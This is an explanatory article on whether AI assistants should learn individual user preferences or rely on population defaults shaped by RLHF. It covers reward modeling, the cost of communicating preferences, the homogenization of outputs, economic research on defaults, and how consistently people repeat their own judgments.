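# Learning individual preferences or relying on population defaults in AI assistants: gains and costs

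## What is the difference between a population default and a learned preference?

Two people can send the same request to an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and want different answers. For example, a physical therapist and a patient might each type "What helps with lower back pain?" The therapist wants to know which exercises have worked in trials, at what dose, and for which kinds of patient, while the patient wants to know what to do this evening and when to worry. An assistant that knows nothing about either of them will give both much the same reply, probably a few gentle exercises and advice to see a doctor if the pain lasts.

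That reply is the population default, the response an assistant gives when it knows nothing about the user, shaped by training on many people's preferences. A learned preference is information about what one person wants, drawn from what that person has said or chosen. The assistant uses it to depart from the default and improve personal alignment, the match between its output and what this user wants. In the example, the default already suits the patient fairly well but suits the therapist badly, so the therapist has more to gain from an assistant that learns.

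### How a default arises

Developers start with a language model trained on a large body of text, then collect comparisons from annotators, who are often paid. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. The developers use these judgments to fit a reward model, which scores how good a response is, and then train the assistant to produce responses that score highly. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey the procedure as a kind of voting. They point out that it treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a single right answer.

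The usual way to get from marks to scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It ties the chance that a person prefers response A to response B to the difference between the two scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

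Suppose two answers differ only in length, and 60% of users always prefer the short one while 40% always prefer the long one. If the data don't record who made each choice, the reward model is trained only on the short answer's 60% win rate. The best-fitting score for the short answer is then ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than the score for the long one. The difference would be the same if every user slightly preferred short answers and picked them 60% of the time, so the model represents a firm disagreement between users as a weak shared preference.

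Training can then turn the weak preference into a strong one. In the idealized version that Halpern and colleagues describe, the trained assistant's probability of giving a response is proportional to its original probability times e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β sets how strongly training favors high scores. Here, that multiplies the odds of a short answer by 1.5^β. If the model originally gave short and long answers equally often, it gives short answers 60% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 5, and 98% at β = 10. At β = 10, the 40% of people who want long answers get them less than 2% of the time. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers go further and replace a split vote with the majority's label before they fit anything. The reward model then gets no information about what the 40% prefer.

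### What pooled training optimizes

A single assistant for everybody can often do better than siding with the majority, because people differ in how much they care. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) sort users into types, give each type its own reward function, and argue that a single assistant should maximize the average reward across users. Their argument relies on a property of Bradley–Terry scores. Adding a constant to all of one person's scores changes none of that person's choices, so no amount of choice data can determine the constant. A rule for combining people's scores therefore makes sense only if the constants don't affect which option it picks. Averages and other weighted sums meet this condition, but maximizing the score of the worst-off user does not.

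With enough data, pooled training ranks responses by their Borda count rather than by average reward. The Borda count is a voting score equal to the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers the response to a randomly chosen alternative. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, intense dislike counts for little more than clear dislike. In one example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of users slightly prefer answer B to answer A (a score of 1 against 0.5), while the remaining 10% find B offensive (−10 against 0.5). A has the higher average reward (0.5 against −0.1), but B wins about 56% of the pooled comparisons, so pooled training favors B.

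In another of their examples, a third of users badly want long summaries, a third badly want short ones, and the rest mildly prefer a medium length. Short and long each have an average reward of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium, yet the Borda count ranks medium first. Medium beats either alternative by only roughly 50.3% to 49.7%, so the example is better evidence for the direction of the error than for its size.

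The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the annotators saw, so a default partly reflects how someone assembled the dataset. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions and found that a different mix of alternatives could reorder the options in 306 of them and change the top option in 136. These shares could be quite different for chatbot replies.

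Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons, however many are collected. If we multiply everyone's rewards in any population by 100, then add indifferent people until the original users make up one in a hundred, the average reward stays the same, but 99 of every 100 comparisons are now coin flips. With larger multipliers and proportionally more indifferent people, the data approach pure coin flipping whatever the average was.

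Knowing which pairs of choices came from the same person is enough to estimate how much people differ, and so to correct part of the error. With fuller information about who made each choice, the correction can be exact in theory. Shirali and colleagues tried this on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, with three simulated user types who cared only about length. A reward model fitted to anonymous labels agreed with the true average reward in 89.6% of test cases, while one fitted to labels on which all three types agreed reached 93.9%. This improved the default, but every user would still get the same assistant.

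### Ways to depart from the default

The simplest way to depart from the default is to put an instruction in the prompt. The therapist adds "I treat back pain for a living, give me doses and trial evidence", and the assistant has the information it needs for that conversation. This has a communication cost, the time and effort a user spends telling the assistant what they want, which the therapist incurs again in every new chat.

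A standing instruction is text that the user writes once and the assistant receives with every chat. A user profile is a stored summary of a user's traits and preferences that the system gives the model along with a request. The user may write it, or another model may infer it from behavior, which Sampson and Bogen (2025) call user modeling in *It's (Getting) Personal*. Memory is a product feature that saves or retrieves information from earlier conversations for use in later ones, though the saved information can become outdated. These methods all give text or other stored information to a shared model without changing its weights (the numbers set by training).

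An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train for one user or group while the main model stays fixed. A per-user reward model scores responses based on one person's past choices, and the system can use it to pick the best of several drafts or to train an adapter. Separate reward models require training time and storage for each user or type of user. Sampson and Bogen found that companies mostly fine-tune models for segments of users or for whole fields such as law, and seldom for individuals.

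The main assistants in late 2026 rely on the cheaper methods, such as memory and standing instructions. Vonk (2026) reports in *Which AI assistant?* that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all offered both by September, though Gemini's memory needs a personal account with the activity setting on, and ChatGPT limits instructions to 1,500 characters on the free plan and 5,000 on paid ones. ChatGPT's memory system, which began rolling out in June, condenses many past conversations in the background into a summary that the user can read and correct. Claude's memory keeps a running summary of a user's role and preferences. In January, Google introduced Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search data. Neither OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) nor Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* lists an adapter or a reward model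 for a single subscriber.

### Better than what?

Gemini has a "Try without personalization" button, which according to Google regenerates a personalized reply without the personal material, so a user can compare the two. Companies tend to advertise personalization with this kind of comparison. In *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement of its new memory system, someone asks what to buy to get automatic flash exposure from an underwater camera setup. Without memory, ChatGPT returns a long checklist and leaves the user to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it names a trigger that fits the user's camera housing and flash. The second answer is plainly more useful, but OpenAI picked the example, and most of the improvement comes from knowing what equipment the user has, which the user could have typed in one line, and little of it from knowing the user's taste.

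A gain over generic output may also mean only that the generic output was poor. The earlier population that splits 60/40 on length can show how much this matters. Two thirds of its users could be patients, 80% of whom want short answers, and one third therapists, 20% of whom do. Overall, 60% of users would still want short answers.

| What the assistant sends | Users who get the length they want |
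|---|---|
| Long answers to everyone | 40% |
| Short answers to everyone | 60% |
| Short answers to patients, long ones to therapists | 80% |
| The length each user prefers | 100% |

An evaluator who compares the bottom row with the top row will report a 60-point gain from personalization. Of those points, 20 come from fixing the default, which requires no knowledge of any particular user, 20 come from knowing the user's occupation, and only the last 20 require learning what the individual wants.

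Real measurements have the same problem. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on pairs of answers in which the better one fits a particular user's stated needs. Random guessing would be right half the time, but reward models given no information about the user are right in 70–75% of cases, because much of what individuals ask for (clear structure, advice they can act on, a constructive tone) is what nearly everyone likes. A personalized model that scored 75% would therefore do little or no better than models that have no information about the user.

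A well-estimated population average is a fairer baseline for personalization than an off-the-shelf model. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) make this comparison easy in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. They write each user's weights as w + d, where w is common to all users and d is that user's own deviation. Setting every d to zero leaves a default estimated from the same people's choices. They fitted the model to 200 participants in Community Alignment, a dataset of people's choices between AI responses, and tested it on held-out choices. An off-the-shelf reward model predicted 64% of those choices and the fitted model 67%. Removing the personal terms changed the accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so almost all of the gain came from a better default. A study that compared the fitted model only with the off-the-shelf one would have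 wrongly attributed the three-point gain to personalization.

That could mean that these users hardly differ, or that the method cannot detect their differences. To check, Eldagla and colleagues invented users with opposed tastes and ran the method on them. In one test, preferences fitted to each user predicted 91% of choices, while a single shared set predicted 52%, so the method does detect strong individual preferences of the kind they planted. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that it could still miss preferences that are weaker or take a different form.

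Comparisons with a group average are rarer and weaker. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) split 21 annotators into two clusters and fitted a reward model to each. The cluster models picked the preferred response in 53.2% and 52.7% of held-out pairs, compared with 52.1% for one pooled model. All three were barely better than chance, and with so few annotators, the differences between them are almost no evidence that clustering helps.

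A user profile can also easily blur the difference between a group and an individual. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark drawn from the logs of a large Chinese assistant, describes each user by seven coarse traits: feedback habits, age band, device price tier, intensity of use, stage of life, region and schooling. Two users with the same seven codes have the same profile, even if their tastes differ widely. An assistant that follows such a profile is adapting to a group, much like the one in the third row of the table, which gives a long answer to a therapist who likes short ones.

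## When is it rational for a user to accept the default?

Telling an assistant what you want takes effort, so its first guess can be worth keeping even when it doesn't quite match your preferences. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models this trade-off mathematically. The model covers a person who could do the task alone, such as a researcher writing an abstract, and an assistant whose output is correct. The only uncertainty is how closely the output matches the person's taste.

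### The model

Suppose we can score one trait of an output, such as how formal an email sounds. The average person wants a score of 50, and the standard deviation across people is 10. Castro and colleagues assume that preferences follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that the assistant has learned this distribution in training. If the user says nothing about formality, the assistant's best guess is the population default, which is the mean of 50.

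The user can also send a message, which, in the model, is a noisy signal of the user's preference. The message represents the whole exchange, and the user chooses how precise to make it. A long prompt with examples, or several rounds of edits, is more precise than "Make it friendlier."

The assistant then uses Bayes' rule to combine the message with what it knows about the population. With normal distributions, the result is a weighted average:

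output = (1 − u) × message + u × population mean

Here u is the weight the assistant gives the population mean. It equals the noise variance divided by the sum of the noise variance and the population variance, so a noisier message means a larger u. Statisticians call this kind of estimate shrinkage because it pulls one person's data toward the average.

The user wants a small fidelity error, the squared distance between the output they receive and the output they would have preferred. If we measure distance in standard deviations and write d for the user's distance from the mean, the expected error is

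u²d² + u(1 − u)

The first part of the error comes from the pull toward the mean, and the second from noise in the message that ends up in the output. If the user sends no message, u = 1 and the error is d².

Castro and colleagues measure the communication cost by how much information the message carries, which works out to −½ ln u. Silence costs nothing, cutting u to a quarter takes one bit of information, and a perfectly exact message would cost infinitely much. A number λ converts this effort into the same units as the fidelity error. The user therefore picks u to minimize

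loss = u²d² + u(1 − u) − (λ/2) ln u

The user can also do the task alone, which gives exactly the preferred output at a fixed cost Γ.

### Who says nothing

Castro and colleagues prove that a user's distance from the mean determines what the user does. Users near the mean accept the default. Those farther out send a message, and put more into it the farther out they are. The most unusual users work alone if Γ is low enough. For λ = 1, the formula gives the following values.

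| Distance from the mean (d) | Weight left on the mean (u) | Fidelity error | Communication cost | Total loss | Loss if the user said nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.866 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 1.01 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 1.12 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 1.28 | 9.00 |

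The cutoff for speaking up is √(½ + λ/4), or 0.866 standard deviations. This formula holds when λ is at least as large as the population variance; for smaller λ, the cutoff has to be solved numerically. In a normal population, about 61% of users are within 0.866 standard deviations of the mean and therefore say nothing.

Users just inside the cutoff for accepting the default get the worst match. Someone who wants a formality score of 58 receives 50, because a message would not improve the match quite enough to justify the effort of writing it. For someone who wants 70, the default is far enough off that a detailed message is clearly worthwhile, and this user ends up with about half the first user's fidelity error. The second user is still worse off overall because writing the message took a lot of effort, and total loss always rises with distance from the mean.

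People near the mean have another reason to stay quiet: a vague hint can make the output worse. If a user at d = 0.5 sends a message that leaves u at 0.5, the expected error rises from 0.25 to 0.31, before counting the user's effort. This happens because the assistant reacts to the noise in the message as well as to its meaning.

If nobody could communicate, the average loss would be 1, the population variance. When people can send messages at λ = 1, the average loss falls to about 0.51, and only the 39% who send one benefit.

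How much the option to work alone matters depends on Γ. If Γ = 1, everyone beyond about 1.45 standard deviations (15% of users) works alone, and 24% send messages. If Γ = 1.4, fewer than one user in 10,000 works alone, because total loss grows slowly with distance once people communicate. If Γ is below 0.75, nobody sends a message, because anyone who dislikes the default enough to correct it would rather work alone.

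Lowering λ makes more people speak up, but slowly:

| λ | Cutoff (standard deviations) | Users who say nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.73 | 92% |
| 1 | 0.87 | 61% |
| 0.25 | 0.61 | 46% |
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 14% |

At λ = 0.25, users who cross the cutoff go directly from sending no message to sending a fairly detailed one, and their fidelity error drops from 0.37 to 0.14.

These shares depend only on the ratio of λ to the population variance. The row for 0.25 can therefore describe an assistant that is four times easier to instruct, a trait on which people's tastes are twice as spread out, or a message that the assistant remembers and applies to four tasks in which the user wants the same thing. Castro and colleagues do not estimate λ from real users, so the percentages show how the model behaves and are not forecasts for any product.

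### Why outputs become more alike

When many people accept the default, their outputs vary less than their preferences, an effect Castro and colleagues call homogenization. They prove that this happens if everyone uses the assistant, and that the variance of outputs keeps falling as λ rises. Users who send no message all get the same formality score, and those who send one get an output that is, on average, closer to the mean than they wanted. At λ = 1, a user who wants 70 gets about 66. In that example, the variance of outputs across the population is about 0.53, roughly half the variance of preferences.

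The assistant in this proof knows the exact distribution of preferences in the population and makes the best possible estimate from each message. A more capable model would therefore not remove the effect, but making it easier for users to communicate their preferences would reduce it. Castro and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which AI help made individual short stories more creative but also more similar to each other. That fits the theorem, but the same pattern could arise if writers borrowed the same plot ideas from a model, without any trade-off between effort and taste.

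The effect can grow if developers train the next assistant on these outputs. Castro and colleagues study this by replacing the population distribution the assistant assumes with the distribution of the previous round's outputs, then letting the same users choose again. The new distribution is narrower, so the assistant gives less weight to the same message. Unusual users must put in more effort to get the same result, and some accept a worse match instead, so the next round's outputs vary even less.

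The most unusual users determine whether this ends with identical outputs for everyone. If no preference lies more than some distance B from the mean, the most anyone can gain by speaking is B². The effort needed to move the assistant grows without limit as it becomes more confident, so eventually everyone accepts the default. Castro and colleagues prove that the outputs then collapse to a single point after finitely many rounds. If some people's preferences lie beyond any given distance from the mean, someone always finds it worthwhile to speak, and the outputs cannot fully collapse in finitely many rounds. Their variance might still approach zero. Castro and colleagues believe this happens for a normal distribution but have not proved it.

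People who work alone slow the spiral down. As long as Γ is finite, the variance of outputs stays above a positive floor. In simulations, the variance falls and rises in cycles. As outputs narrow, the most unusual users leave, their own work widens the training data, and they return once the assistant improves. Developers can also add fresh human writing to the training data, but the effect depends heavily on whose writing they add. The simulated variance settled at 0.57 when 1% of the data came from the people with the most extreme tastes, and at 0.05 when 50% came from people around the mean.

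The spiral is close to a worst case, because in the basic version each generation learns only from the latest outputs. Castro and colleagues cite earlier research in which models did not collapse when developers added synthetic data to the original human data instead of replacing it. The one-round result doesn't depend on how later generations are trained.

### How well the assumptions hold

The 61% figure is the share of users who would accept the default on a single trait. Suppose people have ten unrelated traits, each like formality at λ = 1. The average user would then state a preference on about four of them, and fewer than 1% of users would accept the default on all ten.

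Real preferences are also correlated. People who want a greeting in an email probably want a polite closing too, so the assistant can infer several preferences from one answer. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, model this with yes-or-no preferences. Each user starts in one of two groups with opposite tastes on n features, and each preference then flips with probability p. The assistant asks about k features and guesses the rest. The user's utility is n − k − B, where B is the number of wrong guesses, so answering a question lowers utility as much as one wrong guess does.

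With ten features, equal groups and p = 0.1, an assistant that asks nothing gets five features right on average, for a utility of 5. If it asks one question, each of the other nine preferences agrees with the answer 82% of the time, and utility rises to 7.38. If p is 0.4, the answer barely predicts the other preferences, and asking lowers utility to 4.68. Asking one question raises utility only when p is below one third.

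Now suppose one group contains 90% of users. At p = 0.1, the assistant does best on average by asking nothing and serving the majority (8.2 against 7.38 with one question). It then gets nine out of ten features wrong for an average member of the minority. In Castro and colleagues' model, that user would be among the first to speak up. In Park and colleagues' model, only the assistant can start the exchange, and it decides whether to ask based on the average result across users. Real users can volunteer information, but only if they realize there was something to ask for.

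Park and colleagues also tried their approach on data from 5,000 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as liked, treated each question as 0.3 times as bad as a wrong guess, and simulated asking the questions. Asking four questions gave the highest average utility. A designer who cared strongly about the worst-served people would have asked about all ten kinds.

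The model better suits users who know what they want. The physical therapist asking about back pain knows which details would help, but the patient may not know how much detail is useful until an answer arrives, and can't do the task alone either. Park and colleagues give the example of a traveler who doesn't know a city well enough to describe her tastes in it but could easily choose between a museum and a café. An unsure user conveys less with the same effort, which works like a higher λ and makes the default more attractive.

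The cost formula also greatly overstates how hard some preferences are to express. A user can type "500 words" in a second and specify length almost exactly, so the formula fits tone or political slant better than length.

Users in the model also know in advance what the default will be, and commit to using the assistant or working alone before they see any output. When Castro and colleagues let simulated users reject a bad output and do the work themselves, outputs still became less varied over successive rounds of training.

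Pooled training can put the default away from users' mean preference, as Shirali and colleagues showed. Castro and colleagues find that a small shift hardly changes average welfare, because the users it helps nearly balance the users it hurts. For example, if no users communicated their preferences, moving the default a tenth of a standard deviation from the mean would raise the average loss by only 1%, but it would move every output by the same amount as the default. A company that watched only user satisfaction could easily miss a political slant of this size. Users who communicate their preferences undo part of the shift, and they undo more when communicating takes less effort.

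The assistant can also be wrong about how much people vary. If it underestimates the variation, perhaps because developers filtered out unusual views, it gives too little weight to what unusual users say. When everyone uses the assistant, a moderate overestimate can be better than an accurate estimate. This is because the people who choose to send messages are more unusual than the population as a whole, so the assistant should give their messages more weight than the population's variance alone would suggest.

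The analysis above considers one user at a time, but some outputs have to suit several people. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) uses a similar loss (squared distance plus a communication cost) for two people whose assistants agree on a joint weekend plan. What each person reveals changes the plan for both, so how much is worth revealing depends on what the other person reveals.

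### What the older theory of defaults adds

In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, the economists Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009) studied the same trade-off in retirement saving at a large American financial company. Until late 1997, new employees had to state on a form within 30 days whether they wanted to join the company's 401(k) plan, a retirement account to which the employer also contributes. The company then switched to a phone line, and anyone who didn't call stayed out of the plan.

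Three months after starting work, 69% of the employees who had to choose whether to join the plan were in it, compared with 41% of those who could stay out by doing nothing. The second group took 30 months to reach 69%. The two groups were hired in different years, 1997 and 1998, and the company changed other features of the plan at the same time. But those changes mostly made the plan more attractive, so they probably narrowed the gap. Evidently, many of the employees who stayed out at first wanted to join.

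Carroll and colleagues explain this with a model that also uses squared distance. In every period until they act, an employee loses an amount proportional to the squared gap between the default saving rate and their ideal rate. Acting takes time, and some moments are more convenient than others, so a short wait can make sense. But many people also give extra weight to the present and keep putting the task off.

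Without procrastination, people's total losses never fall as their distance from the default grows, much as in the model of Castro and colleagues. With moderate procrastination, people at a middling distance can be the worst off. They lose something every month but never enough to make them act today, so a worse default would help them by making them act. The company's records fit the idea that people further from the default act sooner, since employees who eventually chose high saving rates tended to sign up before those who chose low ones.

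The best policy depends on how much people differ and how much they procrastinate. A default in the middle works well when people want similar things and don't procrastinate much. Requiring a choice is better when they differ widely and procrastinate a lot. If they differ widely but procrastinate only a little, the best default is toward one end of the range, so that people far from it act right away while people near it can wait for a good moment.

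In the model of Castro and colleagues, users stay silent only when silence is rational, but real users may also procrastinate, as employees do with pension forms. Writing a standing instruction to an assistant similarly takes effort now and brings benefits in every later chat. If writing the instruction takes effort λ = 1 for a single task but it serves 100 tasks, the effective λ is 0.01, and only 14% of users would have good reason to leave it blank. If a much larger share did so, that would suggest that people are putting it off or don't know the option exists.

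Reminders may not help much. Carroll and colleagues studied 1,503 employees of another company who had not joined their plan and were mailed a survey about it. Over the next four months, 3.3% of those who answered joined, compared with 3.7% of those who didn't answer. Only 123 people answered, so this is weak evidence. Making the choice easier worked better. When employers offered a preselected plan that people could accept by signing a card, or a simplified web form, participation rose by 10 to 25 percentage points.

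Carroll and colleagues add that requiring a choice is a bad idea when people know less than the designer does. They think employees have a reasonable sense of how much to save but often choose investments poorly, so they favor asking employees how much to save and setting a default for how the money is invested. An assistant could likewise ask users how long an answer should be but rely on a default for which medical studies to trust.

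Sunstein (2012), in *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules*, compares the burden of making decisions with the harm from errors. These correspond closely to the communication cost and the fidelity error. He favors a single default when the subject is unfamiliar and people want much the same thing. He favors asking people when they know the subject, differ from each other, and would like to choose, especially if the designer knows little about them.

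Sunstein says people keep defaults because they put decisions off, take the default as advice from someone who knows better, or see any departure from it as a loss. The effort of acting may also differ between people. In a British pension plan with an unusually high default contribution of 12% of pay, only about a quarter of employees were still at that rate after a year, and lower-income employees were more likely to have stayed. He suggests that they had more pressing worries or less confidence in their own judgment. Castro and colleagues mostly assume one λ for everybody. If unusual users find it especially hard to explain themselves, the model makes the default look better for them than it is.

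Asking users to choose can also be a problem, because some would prefer not to. Sunstein argues elsewhere that forcing them to choose is itself paternalistic, and he suggests asking in a way that lets them fall back on a default. An assistant could do this by including a "just decide for me" button with a clarifying question.

Sunstein's most hopeful proposal is the personalized default, which the designer sets for each person or group using what is already known about them, as spouses do when they order for each other in a restaurant. We can make a rough estimate of the benefit with the model of Castro and colleagues. Suppose the assistant knows a fact about each user, such as their occupation, that accounts for half of the variance in what people want. If we treat each group as a separate population and keep λ at 1, the average loss falls from about 0.51 to 0.33. The share of users who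 say nothing rises from 61% to 68%, because more of them start with an output close enough to what they want.

This calculation leaves out the cost of getting the information and the loss of privacy, and it assumes the assistant has placed each user in the right group. Sunstein also requires a designer whom users can trust. In his 2012 draft, he wrote that accurate personalized defaults have almost all the advantages of active choice, but in the published version, *Deciding by Default*, he reduced this to "most (not all)".

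People who accept a default lose the chance to learn about their own tastes by choosing. A default built on past choices can also keep giving them more of the same. New Rambler Review's *Affording Choice*, a review of Sunstein's book on the subject, argues that he is too cautious here because a designer could build some variety into the default. The designer would then have to find out how much variety each person wants.

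## How much do people differ in what they want from an assistant?

In the model of Castro and colleagues, the gain from departing from the default depends on how widely preferences vary across people. Researchers can't observe this variation directly. They see only ratings and choices, which vary both because people want different things and because the same person may judge the same answer differently on different days.

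### Variation between people and within one person

Suppose the physical therapist and the patient each rate the same long answer about back pain twice, a month apart, on a scale of 1 to 10. The therapist gives it 9 and then 7, and the patient gives it 5 and then 3. The four ratings have a variance of 5 around their mean of 6. Each person's ratings have a variance of 1 around that person's own average, and the two averages (8 and 4) have a variance of 4 around the overall mean. The parts add up to the whole, as the law of total variance requires. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) applies this law to people's responses to AI explanations:

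variance of all ratings = average variance within a person + variance of people's averages

An assistant that guessed 6 for both users would have an average squared error of 5. If it learned each user's average, the error would fall to 1 and stay there. With only one rating from each person, say a 9 and a 3, we couldn't tell how much of the gap would remain next month. Most preference datasets contain only one judgment per person per item.

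Some of the variation within a person can also be predictable. The therapist may have given the lower rating on a busy day, and an assistant that knew this could have sent a shorter reply. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which classifies the causes of disagreement between annotators, separates the systematic variation that a model can learn from random variation.

### Room for personalization

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines the most that personalization can add as the gap between how well one shared model predicts users' choices and how consistently users repeat their own choices.

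A simple model shows how the two parts interact. In each comparison, a user has a stable preference and acts on it with probability q. The default agrees with that preference in a share m of comparisons. A model that knew the user perfectly would predict a share q of the user's choices. The default would predict mq + (1 − m)(1 − q), because it also gets lucky when it has the preference wrong and the user slips. The difference is

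room = (1 − m)(2q − 1)

There is no room if the default already matches everyone (m = 1), and none if people choose at random (q = ½).

Dong and colleagues describe three datasets that researchers use to test personalization. Reddit TL;DR contains human judgments of summaries of Reddit posts, and they kept the judgments of the five annotators who had judged the most. The other two datasets are synthetic. P-SOUPS has simulated users with opposite preferences for expertise, informativeness and style, and PersonalLLM uses eight existing reward models in place of users.

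| Dataset | Who chooses | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% depart from the majority | How often the majority vote matches a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR | 5 people | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated users | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 reward models | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

The majority vote on P-SOUPS predicts individual preferences at close to chance because the dataset was designed to include disagreement. The average for PersonalLLM includes one user whom the majority vote matches only 33% of the time, so an assistant would serve that user better by doing the opposite of what the majority wants.

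Simulated users always repeat their choices, so q = 1 and all of the default's errors count as room. On P-SOUPS, where m is about 0.55, the room is 45 percentage points. If real people had the same opposed tastes but acted on them 80% of the time, it would be 27 points. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that perfect consistency is an idealization. The personalized models they trained gained most on P-SOUPS and little on Reddit TL;DR, as we would expect from the table.

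Dong and colleagues list annotator consistency for Reddit TL;DR as unknown, because nobody asked the annotators to judge the same pair twice. They guess that human consistency is at most 0.9, partly by analogy with Cronbach's alpha, which measures the reliability of questionnaires, not how often people repeat a choice.

The missing number, how often an annotator gives the same answer when asked again, greatly affects how much room there is for personalization. The shares in the table fit a dataset in which all five annotators judged every pair and were unanimous on 51%, with one dissenter on 22% and two on 27%. Two annotators picked at random would then agree on about 75% of pairs. If annotators also repeated their own answers 75% of the time, they would differ from each other no more than from themselves, and there would be no room for personalization. A repeat rate of 90% would leave a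 fair amount.

The 81–87% figure also slightly overstates how well the default matches individual choices, because each annotator's own vote counts toward the majority. By the same arithmetic, a vote of the other four annotators would match the fifth's choice about 77% of the time.

### How often people repeat their own judgments

Recommender-system researchers encountered this limit years ago. People who rate the same film twice often give it different ratings, which limits how accurately any system can predict them. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) calls this limit the "magic barrier" and adds that its position is uncertain, so when two systems perform close to it, the better one can appear worse.

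Few studies have asked people to judge the same AI assistant responses twice, and those are small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of cases, with 74% agreement when they had first called one response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

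With a repeat rate of 68%, the best possible model would predict somewhere between 68% and 80% of this group's choices. If all the pairs were equally hard, participants acted on a stable preference 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), and a model that knew those preferences would be right just as often. The limit would fall to 68% if participants were certain about some pairs and chose at random on the rest.

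Eldagla and colleagues found that a well-fitted default predicted 67% of people's choices between AI responses. If the same ceiling applied to their data, personalization could improve on that by at most 1 to 13 points. This is a very rough estimate, because the two studies used different people and different responses, and with 75 comparisons the 68% could easily be 10 points too high or too low. The researchers also picked pairs that differed substantially, so people may be less consistent on ordinary ones.

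The wording of a question can affect people's answers as much as the passage of time. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models at once, then rated the conversations from 0 to 100 and ranked the models. The model a person rated highest was also the one they ranked first in only 68.8% of cases. Chance would give 25%, so these are real preferences, but people expressed them imprecisely even within a few minutes.

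People's stated general preferences seem to last much longer. In 2023, participants in the same study described how they wanted an AI to behave. About two years later, Kirk and colleagues showed them what they had written, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. People easily agree with their own words, though, and 47% edited them when given the chance, usually only slightly. A person can keep the same general preferences for years and still be unsure which of two answers fits them better.

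Outside chat, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Participants saw six of these choices repeatedly over three to five sessions, with the order shuffled to keep them from remembering. They changed their answers 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Models trained on the choices of the least stable participants made more errors. Some of the changes looked systematic, such as when participants came to consider fewer factors as the sessions went on. If someone has changed their mind after reflection, an assistant should follow the newer view rather than average it with the old one.

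Other answers may not express a preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research showing that people give opinions on questions they have never thought about, often to be cooperative. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators from preference data, the majority judgment on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. An assistant that personalized to such annotators would be learning from answers they had made up on the spot.

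Consistency doesn't prove a difference in taste either. One annotator may always read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive". Both would answer consistently when retested, but their disagreement would disappear if the instructions specified which meaning to use. A similar difference in interpretation may explain a result in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a long delay, their ratings never moved by more than one point, although that is a loose standard for consistency on a five-point scale. Yet agreement between people on similarity of meaning was only 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

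### What kind of information carries the differences

The best large retest comes from surveys. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) analyzed 2,057 people who had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. After subtracting the average answer to each question, they found that 61.2% of the remaining variance was stable and 38.8% was noise.

They then split the stable part again. Some people give higher answers than others to nearly everything, but this accounted for only 6.4 points of the 61.2. The other 54.8 were specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but likes cilantro less. This makes it hard to capture a person's preferences in a few general traits. It may also help explain why the personal weights in Eldagla and colleagues' model added almost nothing. If preferences about assistants have the same structure, knowing that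 a user likes short emails does little to predict whether they want short medical answers.

Ahn and colleagues also tested how much of this a language model could predict from a description of the person. In a related set of 18 studies, GPT-4.1 explained 2.19% of the variance in deviations from demographics alone and 4.44% from a full record of the person's earlier survey answers. A simple regression on the same records, trained on other people's answers to each question, explained 9%. The records therefore contained at least twice as much predictive information as the model used, though 9% is still far below the stable share. In the retest data, a person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of the stable, question-specific part, while the language model recovered about a tenth of it.

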